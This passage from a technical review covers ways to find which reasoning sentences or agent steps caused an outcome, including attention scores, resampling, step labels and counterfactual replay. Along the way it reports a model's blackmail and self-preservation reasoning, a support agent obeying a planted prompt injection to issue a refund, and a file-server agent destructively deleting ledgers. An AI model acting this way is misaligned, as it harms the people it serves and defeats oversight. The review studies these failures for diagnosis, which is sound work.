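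A correlation of 0.22 is not much help, though, to a reviewer who can read only a few steps. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the tenth of sentences ranked highest by receiver-head attention would include about 18% of the tenth ranked highest by resampling, compared with 10% for a random choice. In a trace of 144 sentences, that means finding two or three of the 14 most influential sentences instead of one or two. A correlation of 0.34 would raise the share only to about 24%. Real scores may agree more closely for the top sentences than this calculation assumes.

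The resampling in these comparisons measures a sentence's effect on later sentences, but a reviewer usually cares more about its effect on the outcome. In their court cases, JeaniceK and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between the average attention a sentence received and its effect on the verdict. Recent sentences got the most attention regardless of importance, and most of the influential sentences got less than average. They averaged attention over all heads, so receiver heads alone might have predicted a sentence's influence better.

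Distance between steps explains much of the suppression results too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared suppression scores from QwQ-32B, a larger open model, with annotations of which steps in its maths traces build on which. The scores predicted the annotated links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps, so they added little to a rule that needs no model. This doesn't prove the scores wrong, because the annotations describe the logic of the text, which may differ from what the model used.

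*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) provides some more favourable evidence. For each of 100 short stories, three students marked the sentences that were enough to answer a question about it. In 89% of the stories, the three sentences that received the most attention in the model's last layer included all the marked ones. However, the task was to find facts in the story, which is easier than finding the turning point in a long chain of the model's own reasoning.

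*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used a different test. It ranked earlier steps by their estimated influence on a later one, removed the top-ranked steps, and measured how much less likely the later step became, with a larger drop indicating a better ranking. On one set of maths problems, with a 14-billion-parameter model, ranking by suppression scored 182 points and ranking by deleting each step outright scored 217. A method that needed less computation, because it changed attention in only one layer, scored at most 111, below the 154 for the best ranking by a language model that only read the trace. The test favours deletion because it scores methods by deleting steps, but that can't explain why the single-layer method did so much worse than suppression.

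### Position, repetition and unfamiliar inputs

A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score in two opposite ways. Late in a trace, the same total attention is split among more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But sentences also attend more to nearby sentences, which raises the scores of late sentences because everything that follows them is close. In a trace of 120 sentences, the sentences after sentence 100 are at most 20 away from it, while those after sentence 20 are up to 100 away. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by ignoring close neighbours. Someone using the scores to choose steps could at least compare each sentence with others at a similar point in the trace.

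An important statement can look dispensable when another statement repeats its information. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this with long addition, where it is clear what each step must pass on. When a column adds up to 12, for example, the model has to carry a 1 to the next column. Dalton hid the statement that used the carry and let a 7-billion-parameter model write the rest of its solution. The relevant digit changed hardly more often than when Dalton hid a random statement, probably because the previous statement, which worked out the carry, was still visible. When Dalton hid both statements, the fully trained model's answer changed significantly more often than when Dalton hid a random pair.

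Hiding the pair also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect. Still, the experiment shows that hiding one sentence at a time can miss something the model depends on. This problem could often arise in agent transcripts, because agents often repeat file names, error messages and plans.

Dalton also found that effects on a fixed trace can be a poor predictor of what happens when the model continues by itself. A version of the model from before the final stages of training had lower suppression scores for its carry statements, but hiding the pair disrupted its new solutions about as often as it did the final model's. This may be because small changes in prediction build up once the model starts writing from them.

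Suppression also leaves a sentence in the text while preventing later tokens from attending to it. The model never encountered this in training, so some of the measured change may be a reaction to the unfamiliar situation. Deleting the sentence, as JeaniceK and colleagues did for simplicity, avoids the blocked attention but leaves a gap in the argument that the model would rarely have written. Resampling avoids both problems because the model writes every replacement itself.

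### Access to the model

Both attention methods require the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside reviewer of a commercial model usually doesn't. Deleting steps needs only the probabilities the model assigns to a given text.

One workaround is to have an open model read the transcript instead. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, did something similar while studying how to stop others from training copies of a model on its reasoning traces. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 maths traces, then that model and an unrelated 3-billion-parameter model each scored the sentences using its own receiver heads. The rank correlation was high, at 0.70, but the models' top-five lists typically shared only two or three sentences. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.67 and the lists shared about two. Two models can also agree because both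 give high scores to the same positions in a text, so the high correlation doesn't show that either model found the sentences that mattered.

Reading attention weights takes some extra work even with full access to the model. Software for running models quickly often doesn't return them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) sometimes had to pass the same text through the model a second time to get them, and recorded only five layers per model. The number of weights also grows with the square of the length of the text. For an average failed search run of 65,100 tokens, a single head computes about 2.1 billion weights. A model with 1,920 heads would compute about 4 trillion, so the software has to average them by step as it computes them.

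### Attention in agent transcripts

*AttnSR* (2026) does this kind of averaging for whole agent runs, in order to decide which steps to reward during training. It calculates how much each step attends to each earlier one, then works backwards from the last step. If G[j, k] is the attention from step j to step k, the relevance of step k is

a(k) = 0.85 × the sum over later steps j of a(j) × G[j, k],

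with the last step's relevance set to 1. A step can therefore score well without any attention from the last step. If step 10 gives 0.3 of its attention to step 7, and step 7 gives 0.4 to step 4, that path adds 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.4, or about 0.09, to the relevance of step 4. A further correction lowers the scores of recent steps.

With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 97.1% of simulated household tasks, compared with 91.2% after ordinary training. Rewards that simply increased for later steps gave 92.3%. This suggests that attention carries some information about which steps mattered, beyond their position. But the two reward schemes differed in other ways, and each result comes from a single training run. The method produced no detectable gain on an online shopping task.

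Attention also can't show whether a step was good or bad. *AttnSR* uses the outcome to decide, giving attended steps a positive reward if the run went better than average and a negative one if it went worse. A reviewer would have to read the step and judge it.

A more serious problem for reviewers is that an agent's mistake may be to ignore something. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) measured attention in three models doing web research. Tool results made up most of the text, but the agents' own reasoning received most of the attention, and old results in the middle of a run received little. In the file-server run, the agent only skimmed the trial output that listed the ledgers. If it missed the ledgers because they received little attention, ranking steps by attention would lead the reviewer to miss them too.

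Long runs are also hard for these methods. Suppression agrees best with resampling when sentences are close together, but *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that the causes of an agent's behaviour often lie far back in the run, and that a single component often can't explain unsafe behaviour. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues found that the causes of errors were similarly spread out inside the model. They studied a web agent that, in 32.6% of its actions, tried to use buttons and search boxes that did not exist. Disturbing any one attention head made little difference in most cases, and their best combined adjustment of heads and other components fixed only 8.9% of the errors.

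Hiding several steps at once, as Dalton did with the carry statements, would catch some of these joint causes. But a transcript of 500 steps has 124,750 pairs, so testing every pair would take about 250 times as many passes as testing each step alone.

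## Is influence concentrated in planning and backtracking steps?

Resampling takes many reruns, and the attention methods need the model's weights. A reviewer could avoid both if influential sentences were usually of a recognisable kind. Bogdan and colleagues concluded that the sentences that do most to steer a trace, which they call "thought anchors", are typically planning or backtracking sentences. A language model can label these with little compute, so if the pattern holds generally, a reviewer could choose what to read from the labels alone.

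### Eight types of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the sentences in their 20 maths traces into eight types. The examples below, except the final answer, come from the base-16 trace.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Calculates something | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | "I know that 2¹⁸ = 262,144" | 20.1% |
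| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | "Let me compute each term" | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here" | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "So, 419,430 in decimal" | About 15% together with self-checking |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again" | See above |
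| Problem setup | Restates the problem | Sentence 0, which repeats the question | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" | 0.7% |

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. GPT-4o labelled "Let me check that" in sentence 4 as uncertainty, but labelled the similar sentence in the table as self-checking. Its instructions classed proposals of alternative plans as uncertainty, yet it labelled sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe", as planning. A reviewer who reads both planning and uncertainty sentences would catch sentence 13, but might still miss a doubt labelled as self-checking.

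### How plans and calculations can both come first

Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher average counterfactual importance than fact retrieval or computation sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. When they instead measured importance by forcing the model to answer early, computation sentences had the highest average importance.

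Both findings can be true because forcing an answer gives a high score to the sentence that produces a result, while resampling gives a high score to the sentence that made that result likely. In the base-16 trace, those would be sentences 41 and 13, respectively.

The replacement sentences support this explanation. When the model rewrote a computation sentence, the new version usually meant much the same thing. The meaning changed more often when it rewrote planning and uncertainty sentences, so the trace had more chances to change direction at those points.

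However, a rewritten uncertainty sentence was usually still an uncertainty sentence, so the score depends more on which doubt the model raised than on whether it raised one. The label doesn't distinguish one doubt from another, though their effects can differ greatly. In the geometry problem, only one of two similar suggestions of an error changed the outcome.

Position may also explain part of the ranking. Problem setup comes near the start of a trace and scored fairly high, while final answers come near the end and scored lowest. Early sentences have more of the trace left to affect. Self-checking, which tends to come in the second half, also scored low, even though receiver heads attended heavily to it, as they did to planning and uncertainty. Hartman and colleagues also report that many of the most-attended sentences are planning or self-reflective, in both maths and general-knowledge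 traces. Their evidence uses the same attention scores, so it doesn't show that these sentences changed the answers.

Du and colleagues provide a more independent check. They split traces at blank lines and counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. They calculated the share of each step type that was consequential when Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, worked on competition and school maths problems.

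In correct responses, computation and uncertainty steps were most often consequential when the model's thinking mode was on, and uncertainty and self-checking steps when it was off. In incorrect responses, final-answer steps were most often consequential in both modes. With thinking off, the model often seemed to produce a wrong answer at the end that its earlier steps had not led to.

Uncertainty steps are therefore still fairly influential in this second study, but planning steps don't rank first in any of the four groups. The studies differ in models, measures and step length. Bogdan and colleagues also left out sentences written after the rollouts had settled on an answer, which would remove many final answers. Still, a reviewer who read only the planning and uncertainty steps of failed runs would skip the type that was most often consequential in wrong answers.

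### Blackmail, court cases and false premises

For the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues used different types, including assessing the situation, spotting leverage over someone, planning, and stating a wish to survive. None of their types covers doubt or backtracking, so their results by type can test only the claim about planning.

Planning stood out only under counterfactual++, not under ordinary counterfactual importance, and counterfactual++ favours plans because of how it selects rollouts.

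The finding that stated self-preservation has almost no effect is better supported. Macar and colleagues also tested it by inserting self-preservation sentences into traces, some sampled from the model and some from other sources, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. Their labelling instructions make the result more convincing because they counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, not as planning. That should have raised the self-preservation score if such statements had any effect.

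A safety reviewer may still want to read a sentence such as "My primary goal is survival", because a stated goal can matter even when it didn't change the outcome.

JeaniceK and colleagues found a different pattern when they resampled a 70-billion-parameter model's traces on 18 invented criminal cases where its verdict varied from run to run. The influential sentences were generally fact retrieval, such as recalling how much cocaine the police had found. The researchers suspect that a verdict depends on combining many facts, whereas a maths problem needs a plan that the model follows in order.

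This doesn't necessarily contradict the maths result, because fact retrieval was also very common in these traces, and the study doesn't report average importance by type. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences. Sixty recall facts, and 5% of those are influential. Ten state plans, and 20% of those are influential. The trace has three influential facts and two influential plans, even though a plan is four times as likely to be influential. A reviewer who read only the plans would miss the three influential facts.

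*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar et al., 2025) tested how models reason from premises that contradict common knowledge, such as that all vehicles are cars. According to the main text, fact retrieval and uncertainty dominated the reasoning, but the appendix ranks planning and fact retrieval highest, with uncertainty also having a significant effect. The traces averaged only 18 sentences, and the scores measure effects on later sentences, not on the answer. Fact retrieval is near the top in both accounts, but the evidence on planning is unclear.

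Small changes to the prompt changed which types of sentence were most influential. When the researchers first asked the model whether a key statement was believable, planning and computation became the most influential types. In one pair of questions with identical logic, they only swapped "cars" and "vehicles". The three most influential sentences were problem setup, fact retrieval and planning for one version, and computation, fact retrieval and problem setup for the other.

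### One influential turn or several

Labels would also be more useful if each run depended on a single step, since the reviewer could stop after finding it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of a model's earlier replies affect the end of a conversation. The study selected 237 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task one piece at a time and the model did worse than when it had the full task from the start.

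They replaced each earlier reply in turn with "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages, and had the model regenerate all its later replies. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference to the final score, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement helped in 151 conversations (63.7%), and in 100 of those, several did. Influence was therefore limited to a minority of replies, though often more than one. A reply's effect was only weakly related to its position, with a correlation of −0.14 with how far through the conversation it came and about zero with its distance from the end.

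Some of these improvements must be luck. The conversations had all gone badly, so simply running them again would sometimes help. Each conversation also had about six replies to try. If every replacement independently had a 10% chance of helping by luck alone, 47% of conversations would show at least one improvement.

To check whether the effect was only luck, Li and colleagues used 40 conversations from one model to compare replacing a reply against keeping it and rerunning everything after it. Replacement still raised the score by 0.085 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect isn't only luck. They also repeated the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations. In 43 of them, the result was the same in all three runs, whether the replacement helped, hurt or made no difference.

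Li and colleagues didn't sort the replies by type, so their study can't show whether the influential ones were plans. It does suggest that a reviewer who stops at the first influential step will often miss others.

Influence can also be spread out within a single reasoning trace. In the maths study by Du and colleagues, the thinking model's chance of reaching its final answer climbed gradually in 59% of the responses it got wrong. In only 24% did one step account for at least half of the climb. Macar and colleagues saw a similar gradual change when a hint the model never mentioned biased its answer.

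### What a reader of plans and doubts would catch

Planning and uncertainty sentences together make up 29.5% of the sentences in the maths traces, or about 42 in a trace of 144. A reviewer who reads only those sentences therefore has to catch well over 30% of what is worth flagging to beat reading the same number at random.

Whether it does depends on how often each kind of sentence matters. Let b be the share of sentences the reviewer reads, and r the number of times more likely a planning or uncertainty sentence is to be worth flagging than any other. Then

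recall = b × r / (b × r + 1 − b).

With b at 0.295, this gives:

| Times as likely to be worth flagging | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 81% |

Even if steps that plan or express doubt are three times as likely to be worth flagging as other steps, a reviewer who reads only those steps will miss 44% of the steps worth flagging. For the reviewer to catch 80%, they would have to be nearly ten times as likely to be worth flagging.

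None of these studies reports the recall of such a rule. Du and colleagues come closest, since recall could be calculated from the share of each step type that is consequential and how common that type is. The result would cover only steps that affected the answer.

The averages from Bogdan and colleagues can't replace this figure. Suppose every computation sentence has an importance of 0.02, while one planning sentence in 20 has an importance of 1 and the other 19 have none. Planning sentences then have the higher average, at 0.05, but 19 of the 20 matter less than any computation sentence, and a reviewer would have to read all 20 to find the important one.

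The base-16 trace somewhat fits this pattern. Of the 74 sentences before the rollouts settled on an answer, eight are plans and 13 express uncertainty. Reading those 21 sentences (28%) would catch sentence 13, the most influential in the trace, but would also include routine plans such as "Let me compute each term".

The rule is less useful for seeing how the model went wrong. The share of correct rollouts fell over sentences 6 to 12, and only two of those seven are planning or uncertainty sentences. The reviewer would see the idea of multiplying the digits by four in sentence 3, but not the calculation in sentence 8. In the trace about page numbers, they would miss the wrong total in sentence 39, because that is a result consolidation sentence.

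Backtracking sentences may need further sorting. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that isolated backtracking early in a trace often accompanies success, while later clusters accompany wrong answers. A reviewer could therefore start with the late clusters, though they may not be the cause of the failure. A problem that is too hard for the model could produce both the repeated backtracking and the wrong answer.

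### From reasoning traces to agent runs

The evidence supports using sentence type to decide what to read first, at least in maths, but not to decide what to skip. It is uncertain whether sentence type is a good guide to what to read first in agent runs, because none of these studies measured importance by sentence type in agents that take actions and get results back.

The rule saves more reading when the agent's own reasoning is a small part of the transcript. In the failed search runs that Liang and colleagues collected, that reasoning made up less than a quarter of the text. If plans and doubts took up 29.5% of it, a reviewer who read only those would read about 7% of the transcript. The reviewer would still have to look at some of the tool output to tell whether a plan made sense.

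The labels also fit agent steps less well, since one step can do several things. At step 4 of the file-server run, the agent opens files, draws a conclusion from them and uses it to decide how to delete the rest. That step could count as fact retrieval, result consolidation or planning. The agent also never backtracks in that run. Part of what went wrong is that it showed no doubt when it skimmed the list of ledgers at step 6, so a search for expressions of doubt would miss that step.

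Sorting steps by the kind of action might suit agents better. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this to choose which decisions of a software agent to rerun during training. It scores each step as

score = uncertainty × (1 + λ × action type),

where uncertainty measures how spread out the model's probabilities for its next action are, and λ sets how much the type of action counts. The action type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. By default, the method selects at most four steps per run.

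These weights are a design choice rather than a measurement of which actions matter, and they may be a poor guide for reviewers. In most of the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the decisive step came while the agent was still mostly reading. A file read can still be selected if the agent was very uncertain, but a confident read of the wrong file would score low.

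## How is the pivotal step found when an agent acts on an environment?

Ranking an agent's steps by the kind of action they take is only a guess about which decisions are important. Measuring a step's effect requires resampling, as with sentences, but the experimenter has to restore the environment as well as the text to its state before that step. Rerunning the file-server agent from step 4 requires restoring the drive to its state after step 3, and rerunning it from step 8 requires putting the 1,900 files back in the recycle bin.

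### Restoring the environment

An experimenter can save a copy of the environment at every step, or start from the original state and repeat the recorded actions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats the actions in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before changing anything, its software checks that every tool result matches the recorded one byte for byte.

Saved copies can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes in its snapshots the state of the simulator and the tools, the identity of the search index, stored observations, counters, and the state of the random-number generators. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show why the random-number state matters. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools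 sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored states had the same checksums as the saved ones, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once they restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched.

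Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The final grade never changed either. Since the test involved no model, it doesn't show how much such a fault would alter a real agent's behaviour.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat. An agent rerun 100 times from the point where it pays a customer could make 100 payments, so researchers work with simulated tools or sealed copies of the environment. Software projects suit this approach well but still need preparation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* sends package downloads to a frozen mirror and answers web requests with recorded responses. It also runs each task's known solution three times and discards the task if the test results differ, which removed 6.8% of one task collection and 9.4% of another. A reviewer looking at a run on a company's live systems may have no comparable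 copy to restore.

The model itself can also give different outputs for the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Server software that removes this effect produced the same text all 1,000 times, but customers of a hosted model usually can't install it.

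An experimenter who compares averages over many reruns can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem for methods that change one step and try to hold everything else fixed.

### The step that decided and the step that acted

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of states, actions and results. At step k, the agent sees a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and all messages so far. It draws an action aₖ from its policy, and the environment returns a result oₖ, which becomes part of the next state. After the run ends, a scoring rule assigns it an outcome y between 0 and 1.

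In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harmful action is the call that issues the refund, but that call only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier. A developer who blames the call or the confirmation will try to fix the wrong step.

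Causal Agent Replay offers five ways to change a run at a chosen step. After each change, the agent decides every later step itself.

| Intervention | What it would mean in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same model | Let the agent decide again after looking up the order |
| Force an action | Make the agent decline the refund |
| Replace a tool's result | Return an order record that rules out a refund |
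| Edit the history | Delete the planted instruction from the customer's message |
| Change the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

Editing the history changes only what the agent reads. If someone rewrote step 9 of the file-server transcript to say the agent had restored the ledgers, the ledgers would still be gone, and the agent's history would not match its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the event in such cases, or changing the history and the environment together.

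Shah searches for the responsible step by resampling actions. For each step, the software keeps the earlier actions as recorded, samples a new action at that step, and runs the agent to the end many times. The step's effect is the difference between the share of bad outcomes in these reruns and the outcome of the recorded run.

### Why harmless early steps look guilty

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. In the file-server run, step 1 only lists the folders. But an agent rerun from step 1 will face the decision at step 4 afresh, and will usually make it better. With the chances of success assumed earlier, the reruns would give these results:

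| Rerun from | Reruns that succeed |
|---|---|
| Step 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 80% |
| Step 5 or 6 | 30% |
| Step 7 or 8 | 20% |
| Step 9 or 10 | 0% |

The recorded run failed, so listing the folders appears to have an effect of 80 percentage points, the same as the effect of deciding to trust names and sizes. More reruns wouldn't distinguish the two steps, because their effects really are equal.

Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the last point at which deciding again could have saved the run. In the refund example, the rule picks the decision to refund, because once the agent has decided, it almost always issues the refund even if the call is redrawn.

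In the file-server run, the rule picks step 8, where the agent empties the bin. Step 8 is also the point of no return, but a reviewer given only that step wouldn't learn that most of the damage came from step 4. The choice also depends on how many reruns the experimenter can do. With only a few, the 20% at step 8 might not be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would then pick an earlier step.

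Subtracting each result from the one before it gives a different answer from the same reruns. Shen and colleagues calculate these drops, which rank step 4 first and correctly give step 1 a zero. The drawback is that each drop is a difference between two noisy estimates.

### Failures that need two mistakes

The file-server failure required more than one mistake. Trusting names and sizes at step 4 would have done no harm if the agent had read the list of ledgers at step 6. An experimenter who scores such steps one at a time can assign both too much blame or too little, depending on what they assume about the step not being scored.

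Shah tests this on a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If both steps are redrawn, the run fails 9% of the time. If one recorded mistake is kept and the other step is redrawn, it fails 30% of the time, and if both mistakes are kept, it always fails. Together, the two mistakes therefore raise the probability of failure by 0.91.

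If the experimenter keeps one mistake in place and measures what the other adds, each adds 0.70, for a sum of 1.40, which is more than the total effect to be explained. If the experimenter redraws the other step instead, each mistake adds only 0.21.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over these cases. It puts the recorded actions back one at a time, in every possible order, and takes the average amount by which each one raises the chance of failure. In this test, a mistake adds 0.21 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, so its share is

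(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455.

Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third step that had no part in the failure. The estimates added up to 0.909.

The number of combinations doubles with every step. Ten steps give 1,024 combinations, and an average failed search run, with about 36 steps, gives about 69 billion. Shah's software samples random orders of the steps instead of testing every combination, but even 50 orders of a ten-step run would take roughly 10,000 reruns at 20 reruns per combination. Shah describes it as something to run on demand, with a fixed budget.

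The method also has to insert recorded actions into runs where they may make no sense. For example, if the agent compares the files' contents at step 4 and finds that most pairs differ, it no longer has a reason to take the later recorded step of deleting one file from every pair.

A separate test used a three-step simulation whose middle step was decisive, and the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified that step. Both tests use small artificial models with known answers, and neither involves a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note this and add that Shah gives no figure for how often replayed actions match the originals. The tests show that the calculations work as intended when replay works, but they don't show how well the method finds causes in real agent runs.

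### A four-step chain worked by hand

Mahale uses another artificial run to compare ways of treating the randomness after a redrawn step. It has four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1:

1. An irrelevant coin flip.
2. A retrieval, also decided by a coin flip.
3. Another irrelevant coin flip.
4. A tool call, which copies the value of the retrieval 90% of the time and takes the opposite value 10% of the time.

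The outcome is half the retrieval's value plus half the tool call's value. In the recorded run the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome is 1. A step's effect is the change in the average outcome when the experimenter redraws that step.

| Step | Later steps redrawn with fresh randomness | Later steps reuse the recorded randomness | Later actions pinned as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
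| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. Each then has a 50% chance of being 1, so the average outcome is 0.50 and the effect is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same result. Redrawing step 3 leaves the retrieval at 1, and the tool call copies it 90% of the time, so the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05. Mahale proves that the irrelevant first step and the retrieval have equal effects in every run of this chain.

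The experimenter can instead let later steps reuse the random draws from the recorded run, a technique simulation researchers call common random numbers. Redrawing step 1 then changes nothing, because the retrieval reuses its recorded draw. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the tool call copies the result, as it did in the recorded run. The average outcome is 0.50, so the effect is still −0.50.

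Pinning holds every later action as recorded. If the experimenter redraws the retrieval but fixes the tool call at 1, the average outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the retrieval's direct effect is −0.25. Its total effect is −0.50, and the other half comes through the tool call, which copied the retrieval.

Mahale then ran two rules on 60 simulated runs of the chain. The point-of-commitment rule selected the tool call every time. The other rule selected the step with the largest effect under the recorded randomness, which was the retrieval in 52 runs. The rules disagreed in those 52 runs even though the chain has only four steps and its workings are fully known. Mahale considers neither rule wrong, since one identifies when the outcome became inevitable and the other identifies the action with the largest effect. A reviewer who receives a list of pivotal steps needs to know which rule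 produced it.

The result also shows how much the refund example depends on the agent reliably carrying out its decisions. Mahale's tool call departs from the retrieval one time in ten, which is enough to move the point of commitment from the step where the agent decides to the step where it acts.

Subtracting neighbouring results also works here, without any control over the randomness. The expected outcome is 0.50 both before and after step 1. It rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after step 3, and reaches 1 at the end. The changes are 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, so the retrieval clearly changed the expected outcome the most.

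Reusing the recorded randomness can hide a step's direct effect. In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval. If the experimenter redraws the retrieval in such a run and the tool call reuses its random draw, the two values always move in opposite directions and the outcome stays at 0.50. The retrieval's effect is then exactly zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. The cancellation is exact only because the two values have equal weight, which Mahale chose as the worst case. Mahale's simulations with other weights produced no exact zeros.

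Both techniques are also much harder to apply to a language model than to a chain of coin flips. The same random number can select a different token once the context has changed. Mahale calculates that if the next-token probabilities in two branches differ by 18%, the best possible method of sharing randomness picks the same token 82% of the time. At that rate, the branches would agree on ten tokens in a row about 14% of the time. The method also needs the full probabilities from both branches, which hosted services generally don't provide.

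Pinning becomes unreliable as soon as the environment changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option a web agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forcing the new run to repeat the old clicks would often mean clicking on something that isn't there.

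### Steps the model always takes

Redrawing can't measure the effect of a decision that always comes out the same. If Mahale's tool call copies the retrieval every time instead of 90% of the time, redrawing it always gives the recorded value. Its measured effect is exactly zero under all three treatments of randomness, even though it still contributes half of the outcome. Mahale describes such a zero as a missing measurement and recommends reporting, next to each effect, how often redrawing changed the action.

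This means reviewers can't use redrawing to find an agent's most consistent bad habits, such as always trusting names and sizes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* deliberately skips steps where the model is nearly certain, which is sensible for training a model on plausible alternatives but would hide such habits from a reviewer.

The alternative is to force a different action. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and made the agent try every available type of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. They then let the agent finish each run as it normally would, which gave 3,115 outcomes. Besides success and cost, they recorded whether the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation, which a score based only on success would not show.

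Each action got only one run. Liu and colleagues point out that a single run can rank two actions in the wrong order, since the better one may do worse by chance. Their categories are also too broad for some purposes. Trusting names and sizes would count as searching, and so would comparing contents, because neither changes anything on the server.

### Replacing a step with a better one

A reviewer of a failed run may care more about whether a better action would have led to success than about what the agent would usually have done. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a language model write up to three corrected versions of each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one corrected version turns the failure into a success.

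CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across school maths, programming, and two sets of web-research questions. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps counted as responsible. This result is less encouraging for triage than it sounds, because it covers only the failures that a single correction could repair. In the other 57.3%, no correction that the method tried was enough.

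The repairs are also weaker evidence than they first appear. CausalFlow executed the corrected programs, but for the web-research questions a model only predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these predicted repairs by hand and confirmed 90.9% on one set of questions and 86.2% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections was also shown the right answer and told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions where the reported rate was only 21.9%. Many of the corrections on that set may therefore depend more on the known answer than on an understanding of the mistake.

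Counting a step as responsible when any of three reruns succeeds can also produce false positives by chance. In the file-server run, the agent still had a 20% chance of success before step 7. Even if none of the three replacements for that step changed this chance, at least one rerun would succeed 49% of the time, and step 7 would count as responsible.

Canale and Soulis remove this luck with a placebo. They rerun the agent five times with the corrected action and five times with its original action, restored and continued in exactly the same way. The score is

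repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

They applied it to 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in the simulated back office. They had kept only failures that the agent rarely escaped by itself, and its average success rate when restarted was 3.5%. A language model read each run and proposed one replacement action. The best of 13 models achieved a repair score of 51.3 percentage points, and five runs were not repaired by any model. Changing a single action can therefore rescue many long failed runs, at least in an environment where most of the difficulty comes from overlooked facts such as an amended policy.

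Canale and Soulis caution that an effective place to intervene may not be the earliest cause. In the file-server run, restoring the ledgers from the bin at step 8 instead of emptying it would repair the run completely, but a reviewer who looked only at step 8 would not learn why the ledgers were in the bin.

### Forked software runs

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* compares single decisions in real software projects. It restores the project to an earlier turn, has the model take a different action, and lets it continue until the tests give a final result. Three of its forks show how the comparison works:

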